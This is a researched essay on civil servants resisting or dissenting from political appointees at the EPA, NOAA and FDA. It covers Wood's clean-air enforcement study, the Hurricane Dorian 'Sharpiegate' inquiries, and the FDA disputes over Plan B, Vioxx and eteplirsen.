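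The administration also made its own mistakes. If Gorsuch had given Levitas the files under the original arrangement, the House would not have voted on contempt. Staff had no control over the decision to withhold them, which seems to have owed more to a theory of presidential power than to anything about toxic waste. Staff were also not responsible for Lavelle's lies to Congress.

Still, the investigators needed to know what to look for. The sociologist Andrew Szasz, quoted by Sellers and colleagues, described the committees as "armed with leaked information" when they accused the EPA of making deals with polluters. Without insiders, Congress might have held routine hearings and accepted routine answers. The case therefore fits the idea of a fire alarm better than a staff revolt. It also met most of the conditions under which theory predicts that leaders will back down: outsiders could check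 the claims against documents, and many in the president's own party sided with the agency.

### Wood's study of clean-air enforcement

Unlike leaks and hearings, ordinary work mostly leaves no written record. Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, looked for resistance in that work by examining how vigorously the EPA enforced air pollution law from 1977 to 1985 and whether enforcement changed when political control did.

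His method is a kind of interrupted time series, which statisticians also call a Box-Tiao model. The researcher takes a long series of counts and models its usual behavior, including seasonal swings and the tendency of a busy month to follow another busy month. He then tests whether the series moved after a known event by more than that behavior would explain. In a common version, the effect of the event in month *t* is

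*z*ₜ = *δz*ₜ₋₁ + *ωI*ₜ

where *I* is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The immediate change is *ω*, and *δ*, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how gradually the rest follows. The effect eventually settles at *ω*/(1 − *δ*). In an invented example, if an agency takes 100 actions a month and a budget cut has *ω* = −10 and *δ* = 0.5, the count is 10 lower in the first month, 15 lower in the second and about 20 lower in the end.

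Wikisum's *Wood* describes the design in more detail, but it is a set of unsigned notes by graduate students that the editor does not vouch for. Wood had monthly counts of how often the agency monitored air polluters and how often it acted against violators. He tested whether three events shifted these counts, and the notes give the direction of each shift.

| Event | What happened to enforcement |
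|---|---|
| Reagan's inauguration and first appointments, early 1981 | Rose at once and stayed high for several months |
| Start of the fiscal 1982 budget, October 1981 | Fell |
| Gorsuch's resignation, March 1983 | Jumped back to the level of 1980 and kept rising |

The rise in enforcement in 1981 is surprising because, if staff simply followed the president, enforcement should have dropped when he replaced the agency's leaders. Wood concluded that elected officials have limited influence over an agency with ample resources and the zeal to use them, and that such an agency can even do the opposite of what they want. One interpretation is that staff expected deep cuts and did as much as they could beforehand. They gave way once the money ran short, and by then Congress had also approved the cuts.

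Wood also showed why monthly counts matter. When he added up the same data by year, the EPA appeared to obey Reagan, because the annual totals fell despite the months of extra activity. Earlier studies had used yearly data and found that agencies were obedient.

The method can date a shift but not identify its cause. An acting administrator ran the EPA for the first four months after the inauguration, until Gorsuch took office in May 1981, so staff who kept inspecting factories during that time were not necessarily defying anyone. The fall in October is also hard to attribute to the budget alone, because it came less than four months after Gorsuch broke up the enforcement office, and a reorganization of that size could easily take a few months to show up in the counts.

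The rise in 1983 also has at least two explanations. In Wood's reading, staff had wanted to enforce the law all along and did so as soon as they could. But the new administrator also wanted this, so the rise is partly evidence that appointees matter.

The early surge Wood found is easier to reconcile with the collapse in court cases because an inspector can visit a factory without asking the administrator, whereas a lawsuit needs headquarters and the Justice Department to agree. Staff who wanted to resist could do so more easily in routine work than in large cases.

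### Cook's challenge and the seven-agency study

In 1989 the political scientist Brian Cook challenged Wood's use of the principal-agent model, and the American Political Science Review printed the challenge with Wood's defense. Wood's conclusion depends heavily on the model, because the extra inspections of 1981 are a failure of democratic control only if the principal who counts is the new president and not Congress, which had not changed the Clean Air Act. A critic would still call it obstruction if staff deliberately rushed cases through before their new boss arrived.

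Wood's next major study, *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Wood and Waterman 1991), found that politicians had more influence. It examined the output of seven agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years, and all seven responded to political pressure. Appointments had a larger effect than budgets, new laws, signals from Congress or reorganizations.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wood's 1988 paper is about the months of delay before clean-air enforcement fell and the size of the rebound, while the later study is about whether output moved at all. Enforcement did eventually fall under Reagan, and it recovered when the administrator changed, so the EPA would also count as responsive by the later study's standard. The studies conflict more directly over whether budgets or appointments have more influence. In the EPA study, enforcement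 fell when the budget did, not when the first appointees arrived, but across the seven agencies in the later study, appointments were the stronger tool. The EPA may have been unusual, or the October fall may have been a delayed effect of Gorsuch's appointment.

If so, an appointee who faces staff resistance can usually expect to outlast it. It is still unclear why some agencies hold out longer than others. *Testing the Theoretical Determinants of Political Control*, a later study of more than 1,000 public organizations, notes that researchers made little progress on that question after Wood and Waterman, probably because answering it requires data on expertise, outside support and budgets for a great many agencies.

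### The counts since 2017

Trump's first term produced no obvious repeat of 1981. The EPA carried out about 11,000 inspections in 2013, 9,500 in 2016, and about 8,200 just before the pandemic, according to Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement* (2025). Inspections fell about 14 percent in Obama's last years and about another 14 percent in Trump's first ones, so no one could tell from the yearly figures alone when the presidency changed hands. Inspections fell much further in the two worst years of the pandemic, for reasons that had little to do with resistance, and had recovered to only 8,500 by 2024.

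EPA's enforcement figures for 2025 seem to contradict the idea that its leaders have stopped enforcement or its staff have stopped working. The agency's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) gives 2,127 concluded civil cases, the most in nine years. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* reported that the agency also counted 8,300 inspections and more than $1.2 billion in penalties, fines and other court-ordered payments.

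Part of the explanation is that fiscal year 2025 began in October 2024, so nearly four months of it fell under Biden. Inside Climate News found that three-quarters of the 61 criminal cases that federal courts decided in the period began before Trump's second term. The type of case explains most of the rest. The EPA can settle an administrative case by itself, often for a small sum, but it needs the Justice Department to sue. The Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, found 16 lawsuits on the EPA's behalf in 2025, according to Briefly's *Trump's EPA issues record low legal actions against polluters, watchdog group finds*. That was 81 percent fewer than in 2017, the first year of Trump's first term, which implies about 84 that year. At least a third of the lawyers in the Justice Department's environment division had left within a year. The EPA called the group's findings "erroneous"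 and said that it wanted swift compliance instead of "overzealous enforcement".

The slow start common to new administrations doesn't seem to explain the drop. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* compared the same months of each year since 2005 and found that concluded court cases were at a record low in 2025, whereas Obama's first year was among the highest. EDGI, the research network behind *The EPA Under Siege*, found that 71 percent of the cases the agency both began and settled in the first year of Trump's second term carried no penalty. Both groups oppose the administration's policies, but their counts are compatible with the EPA's because a year can have many small settlements and hardly any lawsuits.

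The split between routine work and court cases resembles 1981, but it does not establish that staff were resisting again. Inspectors may have been clearing cases before they lost their jobs, or their leaders may have told them to settle quickly and cheaply. Either would raise the annual number of concluded cases. Monthly counts like those Wood used could help separate these explanations by showing whether activity rose before the new appointees took charge or after they gave instructions. Fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, is the first full enforcement year of the second term, so its totals will exclude cases concluded under Biden.

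Gorsuch needed Congress to approve her budget cuts, and it did. The Trump administration proposed cutting the EPA's budget by 54.4 percent, according to EDGI's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025). The EPA's table shows that Congress cut it by only about 3.5 percent, from $9.14 billion in fiscal 2025 to $8.82 billion in 2026. The workforce shrank anyway. The *Staffing Fact Sheet* (2026) from the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA employees, puts the loss at 3,917 people since January 2025. The agency's staffing ceiling for 2026 is 12,312, which is lower than its actual workforce in any year since 1984 and lower than the 12,856 the administration had planned for under its own, much smaller proposed budget.

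EPA employees have again objected in public, most visibly in the declaration of June 2025. But the investigations that forced Gorsuch out depended on subpoenas from committees that the opposition party controlled. Republicans have held both houses of Congress since January 2025, so Democrats who receive a leaked document cannot compel the agency to produce the rest of the file.

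## NOAA's 2019 hurricane dispute and other official inquiries

Like Congress, agencies and inspectors general can make officials explain themselves. An agency can investigate its own leaders under its scientific integrity policy, and a department's inspector general can open an inquiry on her own authority. Both happened in September 2019, after NOAA rebuked its forecasters for contradicting President Trump about Hurricane Dorian. The two inquiries covered the same few days but had different powers and blamed different people.

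### The president's tweet and the forecasters' reply

The most detailed account of the dispute is *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (Gustafson, 2020). Peggy Gustafson was the inspector general of the Commerce Department, NOAA's parent department. Her office held 32 interviews with 26 people, including Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, and collected emails, text messages and phone records.

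By Saturday, August 31, the forecast track had moved so far east that Alabama stopped holding its regular briefings on the storm. At 10:51 a.m. Eastern time the next day, Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". Twenty minutes later, NOAA's National Weather Service office in Birmingham tweeted that "Alabama will NOT see any impacts from #Dorian".

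The forecasters testified that they had not seen Trump's tweet and were answering worried residents, although they appeared to be correcting him. The office's phone records support their account. Six people had called that morning to ask about Dorian, four of them before Trump tweeted. An inspector general, unlike reporters, could check the forecasters' denial against those records.

Trump tweeted about Alabama 11 times in less than a week. On September 4, he displayed a NOAA map that someone had altered with a marker so that the storm's possible path reached Alabama. The press named the affair "Sharpiegate" after a brand of marker.

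The president had some basis for mentioning Alabama. NOAA's wind maps had given parts of the state a small chance of winds above 39 miles per hour, and on Sunday morning that chance was still 5 to 10 percent in one corner. Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, an atmospheric scientist and political appointee, thought this made one of Trump's later tweets fair. But he told Commerce officials that such winds would mean "just a windy day" even if they were certain.

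### How the rebuke came about

On Thursday evening, Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, emailed Ross, who was traveling in Greece. He wrote that the Weather Service seemed to have "intentionally contradicted the president", and that Trump wanted "either a correction or an explanation or both". Ross asked Jacobs for a timeline and handed the matter to his own chief of staff, Michael Walsh.

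At 1:08 a.m. on Friday, Walsh started texting Jacobs and Julie Roberts, NOAA's communications director and also an appointee. He spoke to Roberts by phone at about 2:30. She testified that he told her there were "jobs on the line", perhaps in Birmingham and perhaps higher up. Walsh denied saying this.

Dorian came ashore in North Carolina that morning. Jacobs was supposed to be at the federal emergency agency's response center, but he and Roberts spent the morning in a conference room at Commerce headquarters with department officials. The group began by compiling the timeline and ended up writing a public statement. Most of the participants could not or would not tell Gustafson's investigators who had decided to write the statement.

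David Dewhirst, a department lawyer, typed the drafts on his iPad. He described himself as a "scrivener" taking down other people's words, but several others said he had led the drafting. Jacobs said the first version he saw was inaccurate and much harsher on Birmingham. He corrected the science. He, Roberts and at least one career communications employee also asked to remove the sentence about the Birmingham office. They said someone from the department overruled them. Most of the department's officials remembered no objection.

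NOAA sent the unsigned statement to reporters at 4:45 p.m. It defended the information NOAA had given the president and criticized Birmingham for speaking "in absolute terms" that did not match the probabilities in the best forecasts.

The department argued that accuracy matters in a forecast and that "any impacts" was too strong. In principle, a cabinet secretary may correct an office that works for him, and the White House was entitled to ask why the two messages differed. Gustafson accepted that the criticism was arguably accurate but found this justification "not credible". The tweet was five days old, and one forecaster searched the office's many earlier forecast posts and found none that had been challenged in this way. The Birmingham office normally considers a watch, the milder kind of alert, only when the chance of a hazard reaches 30 or 40 percent. People deciding whether to evacuate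 relatives needed a clear answer, and the forecasters had given the right one.

### Objections from career staff

The Weather Service's leaders responded the next day by sending all staff a message that praised every office's work on Dorian, without asking NOAA or the department for approval. On Monday the service's director, speaking at a meteorologists' conference in Alabama, asked the Birmingham staff to stand, and the audience gave them an ovation. Jacobs spoke there on Tuesday and changed his planned speech to say he supported the forecasters' intentions and that nobody's job was under threat.

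Craig McLean, the career official who ran NOAA's research office and was its acting chief scientist, emailed his staff early on Monday. In the email, *Hurricane Dorian and Exceptional Service* (2019), he called the intervention "political" and promised to pursue possible violations of the integrity policy. He also wrote that the statement had violated the policy, although nobody had investigated it yet. On Tuesday he asked for an inquiry. Within an hour, Decker, NOAA's scientific integrity officer, replied in *Scientific Integrity Filing* (2019), accepting his message as a formal allegation and pointing him to the rules that seemed to apply.

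Three more complaints arrived that week, from the NOAA scientist Carl Childs, the Democratic congressman Paul Tonko, and Jane Lubchenco, who had led NOAA under President Obama (Thomas and Schwarber 2020, *NOAA Leaders Clash Over Hurricane Dorian Scandal*). Because Decker hired an outside body to investigate, NOAA's employees did not have to judge their own boss.

### Who broke the integrity policy

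Decker chose the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonpartisan organization that advises governments on management. Its *Independent Assessment of Allegations of Scientific Misconduct* examined whether NOAA personnel had probably broken the policy, and had done so intentionally, knowingly or in reckless disregard of it. The academy's panel finished in March 2020 and ruled on three allegations.

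The first concerned instructions to forecasters to send press questions to headquarters. The panel found no violation, reasoning that an agency needs to coordinate its messages in an emergency. Three former officials, Lubchenco, Spinrad and Rosenberg (2020), disagreed. They pointed out that the policy lets NOAA scientists speak about scientific matters without approval, and said it was not credible that headquarters had been trying to shield forecasters from reporters.

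On the other two allegations, the panel found that Jacobs and Roberts had broken the code of ethics for people who supervise science. They had issued a statement about the Birmingham forecasters' work without letting the forecasters review it, and the statement came from outside pressure and improperly criticized the forecasters. The Hill's *Report finds NOAA 'sharpiegate' statement 'not based on science' but political influence* quotes the panel's view that senior Commerce officials had largely driven the statement.

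Stephen Volz, the career head of NOAA's satellite service, had authority to decide the case for the agency. In his *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct* (Volz, June 2020), he accepted all three findings. He recommended better training, an agreement on who controls the science in weather statements, and an integrity policy for the Commerce Department itself. He penalized no one and did not tell NOAA to retract the statement.

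Jacobs contested the findings before Volz ruled. His written reply, *Review of NAPA's Findings Regarding Scientific Integrity*, makes three main arguments:

- The policy is about research, so it doesn't cover a tweet or a short public statement.
- The policy defines this kind of misconduct as "intentional circumvention" of the scientific process, whereas the panel took a looser test, reckless disregard, from the handbook that accompanies the policy.
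- The panel accepted that he had objected and been overruled, which is hard to square with deliberate or reckless misconduct.

The first argument is weak, because the passage he quotes on scientists' right of review gives a press release as an example. His argument about the definition is stronger. If a policy and its handbook set different tests, an official accused of misconduct can reasonably ask to be judged by the one in the policy. The third argument is really about whether a person who gives in to pressure is responsible for the result. Volz acknowledged that cutting the sentence about Birmingham, as Jacobs and Roberts had twice suggested, might have avoided the violation, but he noted that they still chose to release the statement under NOAA's name.

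According to Thomas and Schwarber, McLean was disappointed that the panel had recommended no penalty, and he wrote that integrity includes "knowing when to say no" and being ready to leave. Jacobs told Gustafson's investigators that he had considered resigning or refusing, but expected the department to issue something worse without him. He said he would make the same choice again. In Hirschman's terms, he chose voice over exit, and his objections changed some of the wording but not the decision.

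### What the inspector general could add

The panel could question only NOAA personnel, because the integrity policy applies only to them. Lubchenco and her colleagues complained that the panel also lacked text messages and unredacted emails that other investigators had gathered. Gustafson could question the Commerce officials too, but her office did not decide whether anyone had broken the integrity policy or whether the statement was scientifically accurate. Congress's auditors had taken a similar approach to the FDA's decision on the emergency contraceptive Plan B. They examined how officials made the decision but did not assess the science.

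| | Academy's panel | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did NOAA personnel break the integrity policy? | How did the statement come about? |
| People questioned | NOAA personnel | NOAA and Commerce officials, including the secretary |
| Main finding | Jacobs and Roberts broke the policy | The department ran a flawed process and made NOAA issue the statement |
| Commerce officials held responsible | None, as the policy did not cover them | Mainly Walsh and Dewhirst |
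| Penalty recommended | None | None |

The inquiry under the integrity policy found misconduct by Jacobs and Roberts, who had argued for a milder statement, but not by the officials who overruled them. Gustafson's office mostly blamed those officials, though it also criticized Jacobs for leaving out other NOAA leaders and Roberts for bypassing her supervisor.

Press accounts had described possible threats to fire people, but Gustafson found no credible evidence that Ross or anyone else had directly threatened anyone's job. The only evidence of a threat from Ross was in notes by NOAA's chief of staff, who had written that Ross threatened Jacobs in a call at 2:30 a.m. Witnesses agreed that the two had not spoken at that time, and the chief of staff later doubted his own understanding. Jacobs and Roberts did fear for their jobs, however, and Gustafson thought it reasonable for Jacobs to infer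 that his job depended on obeying the White House. Jacobs said that nobody had told him he would be fired.

The two inquiries also allowed testimony to be compared. Roberts told the academy's interviewers that Jacobs had not been "concerned" after his call with Ross. Twelve days later, she told the inspector general's staff that he felt his job, or someone's, could be at stake. Dewhirst recalled "a phone call or two" with the team in Europe, but phone records show 11 calls between his phone and Walsh's from late Thursday to Friday evening, totaling 81 minutes.

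Dewhirst had not saved his earlier drafts, so nobody could verify who had added or softened what. Roberts had deleted her text messages from that night, and Gustafson found her explanation unconvincing, partly because she claimed not to have read conversations in which she had replied. Jacobs handed over screenshots of his own messages. The inspector general had no jurisdiction over how White House staff briefed the president. Opposition control of a congressional committee had helped bring down Gorsuch at the EPA. The House Science Committee, then under Democratic control, was also investigating the NOAA dispute, but Thomas and Schwarber reported in June 2020 that it had been unable to learn much about the department's role.

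Gustafson sent Ross the final report on June 26, 2020, and planned to post it three days later. On July 1 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2020) released a memo in which she protested that the department was holding up the report. She wrote that officials claimed some material was privileged but would not say which, according to KSL's *Watchdog says govt blocking report on Trump-hurricane flap*. The department replied that it was not preventing her from releasing anything. Moran and Shaheen (2020), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate subcommittee that handles the department's budget, told Ross to fix the problem. The report came out on July 9, and officials disputed its findings, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog details storm of political pressure in Sharpiegate* (2020).

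### What happened to the people involved

Roberts moved to another part of the Commerce Department in December 2019, before the panel reported. She and Jacobs received hundreds of abusive emails, and threats against them and their families led to extra security.

McLean lost his post as acting chief scientist in September 2020, a year after his complaint. He had asked new political appointees to acknowledge the integrity policy. Erik Noble, a former White House adviser who had just become NOAA's chief of staff, questioned his authority to ask this. Slate, drawing on the New York Times, reports that McLean said his role made him responsible for ensuring that people followed the policy. Noble wrote back the next morning, "You no longer serve as the acting chief scientist for NOAA." McLean kept his permanent job as head of research.

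The immediate cause was therefore McLean's message to the appointees. The Dorian complaint may also have counted against him, but the emails do not show that. Jacobs may have had little to do with it, since Slate also reports that nobody consulted him about McLean's replacement, Ryan Maue. Maue came from the libertarian Cato Institute and was a critic of mainstream climate science. House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2020) objected that he would be responsible for scientific integrity although he had never worked in government.

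Jacobs was awaiting Senate confirmation as NOAA's permanent head when the findings came out, and the full Senate never voted on that nomination. Trump nominated him again in 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee approved him by voice vote on July 30 with support from its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, according to Bloomberg Government's *Panel Approves Sharpiegate Climate Agency Chief Nomination* (2025). In 2020 Cantwell had said her floor vote would depend on the inspector general's findings. Those findings were easier on Jacobs than the panel's, which may have helped him. He started work in October 2025, and *Neil Jacobs takes the helm at NOAA for second time* (Cusick, 2025) reported that people inside the agency also respected his scientific expertise.

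Less than a week before the committee voted, NOAA put Volz and Jeff Dillen, its deputy general counsel, on administrative leave. Freedman reported in *Two senior NOAA officials were just placed on leave* that both had led the Dorian inquiry, but this overstates Volz's role. The academy's panel investigated, and Volz decided whether to accept its findings. His decision made the misconduct finding official.

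No one has proven that this was retaliation. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said the timing "raises suspicions" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Questions Purge of High-Ranking Civil Servants at NOAA*, 2025). A NOAA spokeswoman said that the inquiry had played no part and that the two cases were unrelated to each other (SpacePolicyOnline, *Senate Commerce Clears NOAA Nominations*). Volz told Cusick that he had no idea what the investigation into his performance covered (*NOAA satellite chief still doesn't know why he's on leave*, 2025). Jacobs was only a nominee at the time, and there is no public evidence that he asked for either man's removal. But career officials can see that Volz signed a finding against an appointee and was later on leave when that appointee was about to return. Even if the two events are unconnected, the next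 official who has to sign such a finding may hesitate.

### Disputes among career staff

Mostly appointees overruled NOAA's scientists, but a 2021 complaint at the EPA was mainly about career managers. It came from four reviewers who assessed the risks of new chemicals, which companies must submit to the agency before making them. The reviewers alleged that managers had pressed them to play down dangers such as cancer and miscarriage, and had sometimes deleted warnings from their assessments. Some of the events dated from Trump's first term, but the reviewers said the problems continued under Biden.

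In September 2024 the EPA's inspector general found that managers had retaliated against three scientists through actions that included poor performance reviews, a reassignment and the denial of an award. The scientists had waited three years for these findings, which did not settle whether anyone had improperly changed the chemical assessments. An inspector general can investigate retaliation by comparing a performance review with earlier ones and asking who knew about a complaint. Deciding whether a manager was wrong to remove a cancer warning requires toxicologists, who may also disagree.

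A dispute at NOAA in 2017 shows that dissent can also help an agency's political opponents. In 2015, Thomas Karl, a career official who ran NOAA's climate data center, and several colleagues published a paper in Science. After correcting for changes in how ships and buoys measure ocean temperature, they found that global warming had not slowed since the late 1990s, contrary to what many people had thought. Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, suspected that the result was politically motivated and subpoenaed the scientists' communications.

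John Bates, who had helped design the center's rules for archiving climate data, retired from NOAA in late 2016. In February 2017 he accused Karl of rushing the paper out to influence policy and ignoring those rules. A British newspaper presented this as proof that NOAA had misled world leaders with manipulated data, and Smith praised Bates for coming forward. Bates's complaint was about haste, archiving and disclosure, and he then told reporters that he was not alleging data tampering.

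A month before Bates spoke out, Zeke Hausfather and other outside scientists had already tested the more serious charge by comparing NOAA's corrected ocean record with separate records from buoys, satellites and floats. NOAA's record matched them well. The scientists could check it because others had measured the same oceans, but nobody outside the conference room at Commerce had a record of the discarded drafts.

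Bates's narrower complaint still deserved a hearing. Agencies write archiving rules so that others can reproduce their results, and a scientist who thinks a senior colleague has broken those rules should be able to object, even if politicians he has little in common with repeat his words. Anyone who defends McLean's right to file a complaint has to defend Bates's right too, even when Bates's complaint embarrasses the agency's career staff and pleases its critics in Congress.

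## The FDA in its signed reviews and decision memos

An FDA drug decision is much easier to reconstruct than the Commerce Department's statement on Hurricane Dorian. The agency's reviewers sign written recommendations, and an official who overrules them normally signs a memo explaining why. Since 2007 a law has required the FDA to publish the file on most approved drugs that contain a new active ingredient, including an account of staff disagreements. The same law forbids anyone, even the reviewer, to change a scientific review once it is final.

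The public record of disagreement is lopsided because the FDA treats much of the file on a drug it has refused as the company's confidential information. A reviewer who wanted to approve that drug may never be able to show that they disagreed. The agency began publishing many of its rejection letters in 2025, but the letters give only its official position, not the internal argument that came before it.

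### How an application moves up the chain

In June 2015, Sarepta asked the FDA to approve its drug eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which had no approved treatment. The disease destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them by their thirties.

The FDA first checks that an application is complete enough to review. Physicians then judge whether the drug helps patients, statisticians check whether the trials support that conclusion, and pharmacologists study the dose. Their supervisors add their own reviews. The agency may also ask a committee of outside advisers to vote in public, though it doesn't have to follow the vote. For a new drug like eteplirsen, the director of one of the FDA's drug evaluation offices normally signs the final letter.

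Legally, the decision belongs to the secretary of health and human services. The secretary delegates it to the FDA commissioner, who delegates it to officials further down, as GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2005) explains. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress.) Anyone higher in the chain can therefore overrule the people below. On eteplirsen, the chain split like this:

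| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| Neurology reviewers, statisticians and pharmacologists | Refuse |
| Ellis Unger, the office director who would normally sign | Refuse |
| John Jenkins, head of the Office of New Drugs | Refuse |
| Outside advisers | Against, 7 to 6 |
| Janet Woodcock, head of the FDA's drug center | Approve |
| Luciana Borio, acting chief scientist, who advised on Unger's appeal | Evidence inadequate |
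| Robert Califf, FDA commissioner | Left the decision to Woodcock |

Califf was the only political appointee among them. Such splits are rare. Unger believed this might be the first time a center director had overruled both a review team and the advisers about whether a drug works.

### Plan B, 2003 to 2013

Twelve years earlier, the reviewers were the ones who wanted to approve an application. Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that a woman must take within 72 hours of sex, and it works better the sooner she takes it, so getting a prescription first can take too long. In April 2003, its maker applied to sell it without a prescription. The FDA's advisers voted 23 to 4 in favor that December. The review staff, Jenkins, and both office directors who would normally have signed the decision letter agreed. On May 6, 2004, Steven Galson, the acting head of the drug center, refused the application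 and signed the letter himself.

Galson argued in his memo that young teenagers are more impulsive than older ones, so easier access might lead them to take more sexual risks. Only 29 of the 585 participants in the company's main study were aged 14 to 16, and none were younger. Others at the FDA shared some of this concern. One reviewer who favored approval thought the sample was too small to assess risky behavior, and the head of the FDA's pediatrics office agreed that younger teenagers needed a separate analysis.

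The reviewers responded with data from the company's study, in which 82 percent of participants aged 16 or under took the second pill on time, compared with 78 percent of older participants. The staff also found five other studies in which women received the pills in advance, and concluded that easier access did not increase unprotected sex or infections. Galson acknowledged that the FDA had never before used teenagers' mental development as a reason to keep a drug on prescription.

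GAO found that the Plan B decision departed from the FDA's usual practice. From 1994 to 2004, the agency considered 68 applications to switch a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale and issued 94 decision letters. The head of the drug center signed only one of those letters, the refusal of Plan B. Advisers reviewed 23 applications, and Plan B was the only one the FDA refused after they had voted in favor.

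The decision also appeared to come before the reviews were finished. Jenkins and his deputy told the auditors that they had learned soon after the December vote that the FDA would refuse approval, and that the direction came from the commissioner's office. The reviewers did not finish their reviews until April. Galson denied that anyone had told him what to decide, but he said that by January he was "90 percent sure" of a refusal. Four days before he signed the refusal letter, he emailed a colleague for help with the wording on teenagers' mental development.

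The FDA replied that senior officials often step in on controversial drugs and cited its approvals of thalidomide in 1998 and the abortion pill mifepristone in 2000. That is a reasonable defense of their involvement, but it does not explain why the scientific rationale came so late. The audit did not examine contacts between the FDA and the rest of the government, so it could not show whether the White House played a part.

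The company applied again, this time for women aged 16 and over. In August 2005 the commissioner postponed a decision indefinitely, and Susan Wood, who ran the FDA's office of women's health, resigned in protest on August 31. After the audit came out that November, she told the Los Angeles Times that "the problem was not in the scientific review" (*FDA's Actions on Pill Faulted*). Her resignation drew a lot of attention, but two Democratic senators, Hillary Clinton and Patty Murray, had more leverage because they were holding up the next commissioner's confirmation. In August 2006 the FDA approved sales without a prescription to women aged 18 and over.

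Reproductive rights groups had also sued. In 2009 a federal judge, Edward Korman, found that the FDA had acted in bad faith and under political pressure. He ordered it to let 17-year-olds buy the drug without a prescription and to reconsider the remaining age limit. By 2011 the agency was ready to drop the limit, but Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, overruled the commissioner, which no secretary had publicly done before. In 2013 Korman called her decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent" and ordered sales without age restrictions. The administration stopped contesting the order that June, nine and a half years after the advisers' vote.

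Judges usually defer to the FDA on scientific questions, so Korman would have had trouble overruling it on his own reading of the trials. Instead, he could compare the reasons given by the officials who blocked Plan B with the signed conclusions of the FDA's own experts. The staff's reviews did not prevent either refusal, but they made both harder to defend in court.

### Vioxx, 2004

During the Plan B dispute, another FDA scientist, David Graham, was fighting career managers, including Jenkins. Graham worked in the office that monitored drugs after approval. He led a study of about 1.4 million patients which found that high doses of Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, roughly tripled the risk of serious heart disease. Scientists had suspected a risk since a trial in 2000, and the FDA had added information about it to the label in 2002.

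In August 2004 Graham planned to tell a conference that doctors should not prescribe the high dose of Vioxx. His managers pressed him to soften this. Jenkins suggested in an email that Graham change his conclusion because the FDA was not considering a warning against that dose. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, after one of its own trials found that it doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In November Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He also said the FDA could not protect the country from another such drug.

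His managers said they were only subjecting an unfinished study to normal scientific criticism, and Galson publicly disputed Graham's estimates. Suppression can be hard to tell from ordinary criticism, but Jenkins's email is difficult to describe as the latter, because Jenkins asked Graham to fit his conclusion to the agency's policy and did not point to an error in his analysis.

Graham's office could advise on a drug's safety, but Jenkins's office, which had approved the drug, decided what to do about it. No step in the process therefore required a senior official to answer Graham's objection in writing, and he went to Congress instead. The Lancet published his study in 2005, and he kept his job. In 2007 Congress passed a law that gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes and required it to publish its review files.

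The evidence on Vioxx was more evenly balanced than the hearing suggested. In February 2005, an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that Merck could sell the drug again, presumably with strong warnings, but Merck never did.

### Eteplirsen, 2016

The staff wanted the stricter decision on eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with Duchenne make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. The drug helps about 13 percent of them make a shortened form of it. Accelerated approval allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a laboratory measure, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

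Unger and Woodcock agreed that dystrophin was a suitable measure and that the drug raised it, but disagreed about whether the increase was large enough to matter. In the best study, the increase averaged 0.22 to 0.32 percent of a healthy person's level, depending on the method of calculation, and 8 of the 12 boys with usable results gained 0.25 percent or less. Unger thought a boy would need about 10 percent to be noticeably better off, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. Woodcock rejected any fixed threshold, because no drug had ever raised dystrophin before and nobody knew how much was enough.

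*Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) sets out Woodcock's case for approval at length, although Borio disagreed with it. Woodcock had told the advisers that regulators work hard to avoid approving a useless drug and think too little about refusing one that works. Patients with a fatal disease are harmed by that second mistake, and they have little say in the standards. She said that accelerated approval had always meant accepting more uncertainty, and that the FDA would sometimes get it wrong. The drug also seemed fairly safe. Woodcock had 30 years of experience at the agency and thought the team was applying the standard too rigidly.

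She also gave a weaker reason, telling the board hearing Unger's appeal that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" because without an approval it would run out of money to study eteplirsen and similar drugs. That may have been true, and an official might reasonably worry about it, but it isn't evidence that the drug works.

The appeal board, which Borio chaired, could judge only the process. It found that Unger had had a fair chance to argue his case and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence. It was still troubled by how early she had taken sides. She had leaned toward approval since 2014, and on May 4, 2016, before she had seen even the reviewers' drafts, she told them she would approve the drug. She finished her decision memo two days before Unger finished his. When she circulated a draft, most of the team offered no substantive criticism because they saw no point in doing so.

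A file with few objections can mean that the staff agreed or that they had given up objecting, so memos alone may not show how much staff disagreed. Surveys of FDA scientists can reveal some of the pressure that the files don't record.

The board also noticed that nobody had formally reviewed Unger's scientific objection. The only person who might have reviewed it informally was Woodcock, the official he was objecting to. The board urged Califf to review the science himself or ask a panel of experts to do so. Borio added her own opinion that the evidence did not justify approval.

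Califf declined to overrule the center director. He said he "didn't think a political appointee should be delving into individual product decisions", BioCentury reported in November 2016. In his decision memo, quoted in BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction*, he wrote that he should overrule a center director only if the available data could not support her. Many defenders of agency science ask appointees for this kind of restraint, but here it let a career official's decision stand over the objections of nearly everyone who worked for her.

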